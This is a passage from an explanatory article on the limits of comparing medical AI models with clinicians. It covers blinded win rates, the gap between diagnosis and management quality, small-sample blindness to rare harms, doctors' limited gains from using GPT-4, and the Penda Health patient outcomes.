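OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, applies the same idea to 44 occupations, including nursing. An experienced professional completes a task from their job, such as writing a report or a care plan, and a model does the same task. Other members of that profession then choose the better result without knowing which one is the model's.

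When a clinician judges a model's answer against a colleague's, a win shows only that the judge preferred the model's answer. If the judge and the colleague share an outdated belief, the model loses when its answer is correct. The result also depends on how well the colleague performs, but a win over a tired nurse counts the same as a win over an outstanding one. Like an agreement rate, a win rate doesn't measure how serious the mistakes are.

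### What a confirmed diagnosis leaves open

A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a good plan. In the Polish study, whether Doctorina got the diagnosis right was only weakly correlated with the quality of its treatment (rank correlation 0.14) and its choice of tests (0.24). In 23 cases it named the right disease, but reviewers rated its tests or treatment below "good". In 14 others, including the case of the man with chest pain, it named the wrong disease, but reviewers rated both its tests and its treatment "good" or better.

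A confirmed disease may have several acceptable management plans, so researchers usually return to expert rubrics to score management. Brodeur and colleagues used five cases with rubrics from 25 physicians. An early version of o1 had a median score of 89%, against 34% for doctors with conventional resources. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a response to the paper by allenlimd, praises the design of the emergency experiment but argues that the gap on these management cases can't be clearly attributed to the model's superiority. Five cases are very few, and a doctor who writes down only what she would do next can score lower than a model that lists everything she might consider.

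A study of 76 patients can easily miss rare harms. If a model makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 100, there is a 47% chance that none of the 76 will reveal it. Researchers can look for such mistakes directly by checking whether the model identifies the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. Brodeur and colleagues did this on 18 teaching cases and found that the model's lead was not significant. On the same set of cases, the model had far outscored attending physicians on how well it presented its reasoning (78 perfect scores out of 80, against 28), so the presentation score would have been a poor guide to safety.

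A confirmed diagnosis also can't show what a patient would have wanted, so doctors get no credit for asking patients about their preferences when a study scores only diagnoses.

### What happens to patients

A model that diagnoses better than a doctor may still do little for patients if doctors don't use it well. On six diagnostic cases that Brodeur and colleagues took from an earlier trial, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, barely more than the 74% scored by doctors with only their usual resources. Testing a model and a doctor separately can't show how much the model would help the doctor.

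None of the comparisons above followed patients to see whether a model's advice improved their health. Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials, which enrol patients first and then record what happens to them. Microsoft plans to test its system at Beth Israel Deaconess on patients in the emergency waiting room, where the task will be to judge who needs care soonest.

In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 patient visits in which some clinicians had a language model that warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. When the clinics later followed up with patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they felt no better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference was not statistically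 significant.

Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so any real benefit would be small and hard to detect. The *Science* study found a difference in diagnosis with only 76 patients, but reliably detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.8% would take about 24,000 patients in each group.
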